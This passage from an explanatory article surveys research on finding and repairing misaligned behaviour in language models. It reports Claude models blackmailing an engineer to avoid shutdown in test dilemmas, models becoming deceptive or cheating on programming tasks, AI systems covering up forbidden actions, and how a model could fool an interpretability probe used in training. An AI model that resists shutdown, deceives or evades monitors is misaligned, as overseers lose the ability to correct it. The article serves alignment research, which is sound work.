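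Restoring an old version also discards whatever the update improved, and it works only if an earlier version lacks the fault. For the longer term, OpenAI planned to refine its training and system prompts to discourage flattery. It also added tests for flattery to its release process.

### A persona that spreads misbehavior

Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning GPT-4o on computer code with security flaws made it give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect they called emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, published in June 2025, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI deliberately produced the same effect, so they knew its cause. They used 6,000 examples of bad advice in any one of eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. After training on wrong advice about cars, the model suggested robbing a bank to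 a user who needed money quickly. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice.

Reinforcement learning had a similar effect on a reasoning model when the grader rewarded wrong answers. A reward is just a number and contains far less information than a written example of bad behavior, so Wang and colleagues suspected that the training relied on something the model had already learned.

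To find it, they used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features, trained on activations from GPT-4o's middle layer. They gave the original and fine-tuned models 44 prompts that tend to bring out misbehavior and calculated how much each feature's average strength had risen:

$$\Delta_i = \overline{f_i}^{\text{ fine-tuned}} - \overline{f_i}^{\text{ original}}$$

They then took the 1,000 features with the largest increases and steered the models with each one. A feature counted as a cause if strengthening it made the original model misbehave and weakening it made the fine-tuned models behave better. They focused on the ten with the strongest effects.

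The most powerful feature, called the "toxic persona" feature, is active when the model reads quotations from morally questionable characters or jailbreaks that ask it to play a role. Several of the other features respond to sarcasm. The rise in the toxic persona feature's activation separated every misaligned model examined from every aligned one.

Wang and colleagues suggest that a model learns to imitate many kinds of characters from its original training text. Fine-tuning on bad car advice can lower the training loss by strengthening a character who would give such advice. That character would also recommend robbing banks, so the misbehavior spreads to topics unrelated to cars.

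According to OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), fine-tuning the insecure-code model on only 120 examples of secure code, in 30 training steps, lowered its misalignment score to 0 percent. Correct health advice worked almost as well, lowering the score to 0.5 percent after 35 steps.

In a broader set of tests, some kinds of misbehavior had not returned to their original levels after 180 steps. The model repaired with health advice was also more likely to write insecure code than the one repaired with secure code. The health advice had apparently suppressed the spread of the bad behavior without fully undoing the training that caused it. Testing on the 44 prompts alone would have made the two repairs look nearly equivalent.

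Both repairs were ordinary fine-tuning on good examples and did not use the toxic persona feature. Steering against the feature almost completely suppressed misalignment in the insecure-code model, but not in a model trained on bad legal advice. So the feature helped explain the misalignment, but fine-tuning was the more dependable way to fix it.

The feature was more useful as an early warning. When Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad training examples, the feature's activation rose substantially with only 5 percent bad examples, while the model still scored 0 percent on the misalignment tests. Misalignment appeared in those tests when 25 percent of the health advice examples or 75 percent of the code examples were bad. The feature was also more active in a model trained to cheat on programming tasks. That model scored 0 percent on the main misalignment test, but other tests showed that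 it had become more deceptive.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this was a fairly easy investigation. They already knew what the misbehavior was, could produce it with a short list of prompts, and had a copy of the model from just before some brief, narrow training. When OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, it also had an earlier copy, but the update combined many changes and nobody had written prompts to bring out flattery. The researchers did find the toxic persona feature among the 100 features that rose most on the fine-tuning data alone, so an inspector might have noticed it without knowing what to look for. But they had not checked whether an inspector without a test for the misbehavior could show that the feature caused anything.

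Later research also complicated the explanation that misalignment comes from one bad character. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reports that fine-tuning on bad data also weakens some features, and that strengthening some of them again improves the model's behavior. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found both strengthened and weakened features in four open models. Steering single features raised misalignment in aligned models to as much as 62 percent, or returned misaligned models almost to normal. The researchers also searched a million web documents for text linked to these features and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination.

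### Training on cases like the test

Anthropic had to repair harmful behavior that nobody had deliberately trained into its Claude 4 models. In fictional dilemmas, the models sometimes took actions such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) considered whether training had accidentally rewarded such behavior, but concluded that the main cause was a gap in the safety training, which had consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats, while the dilemmas let the model use tools and act on its own.

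The researchers tried the obvious remedy on Claude Sonnet 4, generating thousands of similar dilemmas and training the model on responses in which it behaved well. They also tried several alternatives, and measured how often the model misbehaved in three kinds of dilemma: blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

| Training data | Tokens | Misbehavior |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | none | 22% |
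| Similar dilemmas, good behavior | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, good behavior with ethical reasoning | about 30 million | 3% |
| The same kind of data, but more of it | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on examples of good behavior helped surprisingly little, even though in every one the model resisted a temptation very like those in the test. Adding an explanation of why the behavior was right helped much more. Another set of examples worked as well as the largest set of dilemmas with about one twenty-eighth as many tokens, even though the user faces the dilemma in these examples and the model only gives advice. The quality of this advice data depended on Claude rewriting each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. Without the rewriting, the rate of misbehavior was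 19 percent.

Training on similar dilemmas did not reduce misbehavior in separate automated audits, which cover other situations. Training on the advice data gave the best overall result on an older version of those audits. A developer who looked only at the dilemmas would think both repairs had worked, even though training on similar dilemmas had mainly made the test less informative. Kutasov and colleagues therefore consider this kind of training risky, though sensible for narrow problems such as a particular jailbreak.

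Anthropic had trained two released models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, on the test-like dilemmas. Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate fell almost to zero, but in situations far from the training data it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. Sonnet 4.5 also misbehaved more once Lindsey's team subtracted a direction for recognizing tests. Training on the dilemmas may have contributed to that increase, although the audit doesn't establish that it did.

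Like OpenAI's researchers, Kutasov and colleagues explain the behavior partly in terms of character. They think that when safety training doesn't cover a situation, the model falls back on what its original training text suggests an AI would do, and much of that text is science fiction. In one test, Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Training on documents about the constitution and on stories of well-behaved AIs reduced blackmail from 65 to 19 percent in one experiment, even though the stories weren't about blackmail.

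### How far good behavior spreads

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) tested a similar idea and got a much weaker result. The experiment used a model similar in size to OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini. Midtraining is an extra stage between initial training on general text and later training on particular tasks. One copy of the model trained on 230,000 documents about AIs that choose good actions, a second trained on the same number about AIs that choose bad ones, and a third skipped midtraining. All three then went through the same training in mathematics, coding and reasoning, with no safety training.

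On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the three copies of the model ranked as expected, with the one that had read about good AIs first. In ordinary chats, the copies that had read about good AIs and about bad AIs did about equally well, and both did better than the copy that had read about neither. On one benchmark, the copy that had read about bad AIs behaved best. When the copies acted as agents, using tools over many steps, their average scores were indistinguishable. Further reinforcement learning had more effect than the documents.

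Training on documents can have more effect in other setups. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) trained models on documents discussing a specification of how they should behave, then fine-tuned them on examples of good behavior. This substantially reduced misbehavior in dilemmas like Anthropic's. Two models with identical fine-tuning could also end up with different values depending on which specification their documents discussed. The documents may have worked by affecting what the models learned from the fine-tuning. OpenAI's experiment had no such fine-tuning and used fictional scenarios instead of discussions of a specification, so the two results don't directly conflict.

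The strongest evidence that good behavior can spread comes from Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*. At OpenAI, they wrote realistic conversations that test traits such as honesty, openness to correction and concern for people's welfare, and mixed a small amount of this data into ordinary reinforcement learning. Compared with a model that had the same amount of training without the conversations, theirs did better on 44 of 53 other benchmarks. If the conversations made no difference, one would expect about half. (Benchmarks that measure related things tend to rise together, so this is less decisive than 53 separate experiments would be.)

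Training only on health conversations also reduced deception and cheating in other subjects. This is the reverse of emergent misalignment, in which training a model on bad health advice, for example, makes it behave worse in other subjects too.

Jagadeesh and colleagues also tested whether the improvement would last. Prompts to adopt a harmful persona had less effect on the improved model than on the comparison model, while prompts for helpful behavior worked equally well on both. After fine-tuning on bad medical advice, the improved model got somewhat worse at health questions but kept far more of its good behavior elsewhere than the comparison model did. This last comparison was less fair because the other model had had no reinforcement learning, and the researchers acknowledge that some of the resistance may come from reinforcement learning in general.

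Together, the experiments favor teaching a model reasons and broad traits over drilling it on examples that resemble the test, but they don't yet let a developer predict how far a particular repair will spread. In December 2026, after Anthropic had been using its improved methods for several model generations, Lindsey wrote that alignment training often generalizes poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behavior only in narrow contexts. By then, Claude and other AI systems had attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and Lindsey's team wanted to predict how training would change a model's behavior.

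### Editing a fault out of the weights

All of these repairs change a model by giving it more examples or rewards. An alternative is to find the fault in the weights and remove it, as model editors try to do with facts. In November 2026, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues at MIT tested this approach in *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*. They asked GPT-6 Astra to make Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small open model, better at mathematics without training it. Astra could inspect the weights with Python and run Qwen on a batch of problems or texts up to 50 times.

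Qwen has a "thinking" mode, in which it writes out its reasoning before answering, and its developers warn that it tends to repeat itself in this mode. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, 93 percent of its answers ran to the limit of 32,768 tokens. Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) note in *A closer look at "Sparks of Weight-Space Programming"* that Astra had some help discovering the fault, because its instructions mentioned looping as a possible problem. The instructions did not say how to fix it.

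*Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?* (Barry, 2026) reconstructs the edit from the published logs. Astra wrote four pairs of short texts, each pairing a passage of productive reasoning with a version of the same reasoning that went around in circles. The loop direction $u$ is the difference between Qwen's average residual stream on the two kinds of text, scaled to length one.

Astra then looked for the parts of the network that write this direction. In the last matrix of a feed-forward layer, column $w_j$ is the vector that neuron $j$ adds to the stream. Astra changed columns in layers 15 and 19 by

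$$w_j \to w_j - \alpha\,(u \cdot w_j)\,u$$

Suppose $u$ is (1, 0) and a column is (0.5, 2). With $\alpha = 1$, the column becomes (0, 2), so the neuron no longer pushes the model toward looping. With $\alpha = 6$, it becomes (−2.5, 2), and the neuron pushes the model away from looping five times as hard as it used to push toward it. The second coordinate stays the same, which is what limits the side effects. Astra tried several versions on practice problems:

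| Edit to layers 15 and 19 | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | about 9% |
| Every column, $\alpha = 1$ | 33% |
| Every column, $\alpha = 3$ | 48% |
| A random direction | 12.5% |
| 64 columns per layer, $\alpha = 6$ | 55% |

The random direction is an important control, because it shows that disturbing these layers in just any way does not help. The final edit changed 64 columns of 1,024 weights in each of the two layers. That makes 131,072 weights, or 0.016 percent of the model. Franzen (2026), in *'Like gene editing for neural networks'*, reports the results:

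| Measure | Original | Edited |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 7.9% | 48.1% |
| GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) | 13.8% | 67.1% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 21.0% | 62.3% |
| MATH-500 answers that reached the token limit | 93.0% | 33.1% |

The edit also improved instruction following, because the loops had been ruining those answers too. But it reduced the looping without eliminating it, since a third of the answers to MATH-500 still ran to the length limit.

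### What the edit repaired

Qwen's users can avoid most of the problem without changing any weights. Novaknown's *GPT-6 Astra's 6x Math Gain on Qwen Was a Fix* (2026) describes a rerun in which the unedited model, with thinking off as it is by default, scored between 44 and 52 percent on MATH-500, depending on how one counts the answers. The MIT researchers had also used less randomness and a lower token limit than Qwen's developers recommend for mathematics in thinking mode.

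Takehi and colleagues reply that turning thinking off raises the score but leaves the fault in the weights. They are right, and this matters to anyone who wants to use thinking mode. In Jonathan Coletti's replication, the edited model scored 50.2 percent with thinking on, slightly more than the unedited model's 45.8 percent with thinking off. However, the edit seems to have lowered scores on other benchmarks. With thinking off, the edited model scored 2.2 points lower on MATH-500 than the unedited one (95 percent confidence interval 0.1 to 4.3). It also scored 1.4 points lower on GSM8K and 1.7 lower on IFEval.

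The MIT researchers say that the edit lets Qwen finish answers it could already work out, rather than making it better at mathematics. Their experiment with Gemma 3 270M, a Google model that rarely loops, supports this. Astra's best edit raised Gemma's score from 6.8 to only 7.7 percent, and Astra reported that the gain was not established. An edit can remove something that blocks an ability, but Gemma had no comparable block.

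Barry found that most of Astra's effort had gone into a problem that ordinary software can solve. Finding the loop direction took 15 minutes, but choosing the columns and the strength took about eight hours. If $v_j$ is the amount of $u$ added to column $j$, and $h_t$ lists the neurons' activations at token $t$, the edit adds $v \cdot h_t$ times $u$ to the stream. The aim is to push looping tokens away from $u$ while leaving productive ones nearly alone:

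$$\min_v \sum_j |v_j| \quad \text{with} \quad v\cdot h_t \le -\delta \ \text{(looping)}, \qquad |v\cdot h_t| \le \varepsilon \ \text{(productive)}$$

This is a linear program, a standard type of optimization problem. No $v$ satisfies every condition, so the software penalizes violations instead. Barry's solution changed 16,291 weights, about an eighth as many as Astra's, and scored 51.7 percent on MATH-500, compared with 50.9 percent for Astra's edit in the same tests. But it reused Astra's layers and loop direction. It scored 47.8 percent with a direction calculated from Qwen's own answers.

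The formula also shows why Wang, Hsu and colleagues call the edit a special case of steering, since its strength depends on what the model is processing and the weights merely store the instruction. Goedecke (2026) argues in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights* that a smart human researcher could have done everything Astra did. But a general-purpose model carried out the whole investigation, and developers could run many such investigations at once.

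The researchers could not count on each attempt to succeed. Maier (2026) notes in *Weight-Space Programming* that they made only one attempt with each budget. The attempt with 25 runs of Qwen reached 14.1 percent on MATH-500, and Novaknown reports 12.3 percent for the attempt with 10 runs.

Looping is also an unusually easy fault to work on, because it ruined nine answers out of ten, anyone could see it in the text, and one direction captured much of it. Flattery is harder to find. In another of the MIT experiments, Astra had to identify from weights alone which model flattered its users, and according to Maier it failed all four times. When the researchers let Astra see how the models' attention behaved on texts it had chosen, it identified the flatterer in all three pairs, which would happen by chance one time in eight.

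### Using the internals during training

If engineers can't reliably find an unwanted behavior in a trained model, they might try to stop the model from learning it. Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* proposes examining what a model would learn from each piece of training data, then choosing what to keep.

Goodfire's example is a model that trains on mathematics written in the style of a pirate. It gets better at mathematics and also starts talking like a pirate. To separate the two lessons, the company calculates how strongly the training update involves each sparse autoencoder feature:

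$$c_i = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} f_{i,t}\,(d_i \cdot g_t)$$

Here $f_{i,t}$ is the feature's strength at token $t$, $d_i$ is its direction, $g_t$ is the gradient in the residual stream, and $T$ is the number of tokens. An engineer could then ask for the mathematics without the pirate talk, and software would find the relevant features by their labels.

Deleting the pirate part of the update doesn't work. If the update is (3, 4) and the pirate direction is (0, 1), deletion leaves (3, 0). But the training text still rewards pirate talk, so later updates produce it in some other way. Goodfire says it has methods that avoid this problem by not working against what the data rewards. So far, these methods mostly handle relatively simple behaviors.

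The same difficulty is behind the main objection to using interpretability in training. Suppose a probe detects invented facts by reading the first coordinate of an activation vector, and training penalizes the model whenever the reading is high. The model could stop inventing facts, or it could move the information the probe reads to the second coordinate and keep inventing them, which may require a smaller change. The probe would then no longer detect the invented facts. This is why Amodei advises against training models on the results of a scan. Similarly, if developers penalized OpenAI's toxic persona feature during training, a low reading would no longer be reassuring.

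Goodfire accepts that simple versions of the method fail in this way, but reports a version that did not. It used a probe to reward a model for avoiding hallucinations, or invented facts, and ran the probe on a frozen copy of the model instead of the one in training. Training can't change how the frozen copy represents a given text, so the model has to change what it writes to earn a better score, not just rearrange its own activations. According to Goodfire, this reduced hallucinations and kept working over billions of tokens of reinforcement learning. The probe could still detect hallucinations from the trained model's activations.

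That is encouraging, but the frozen copy blocks only one way of fooling the probe. A model could still learn to phrase false statements in a way that the copy represents as true, so developers would need another way to check the facts. Goodfire also produced the result itself and, as with its work on neurons, has a commercial interest in it.

Goodfire suggests training with one set of interpretability tools and testing with another, so that the test stays independent. Training needs tools that take little compute, such as sparse autoencoders, because they have to run constantly. A final test happens once, so it could use slower ones, such as activation oracles. How much this protects depends on whether both sets miss the same faults. Testing tools that normally miss a tenth of faults would still have a 90 percent chance of finding a fault that training had hidden only from the training tools.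 But if both sets look for the same kind of direction in the activations, hiding a fault from one could hide it from the other. Goodfire concedes that its most successful tools share assumptions about how models represent concepts, and that developers would need to test any such arrangement extensively before using it to train a leading model.
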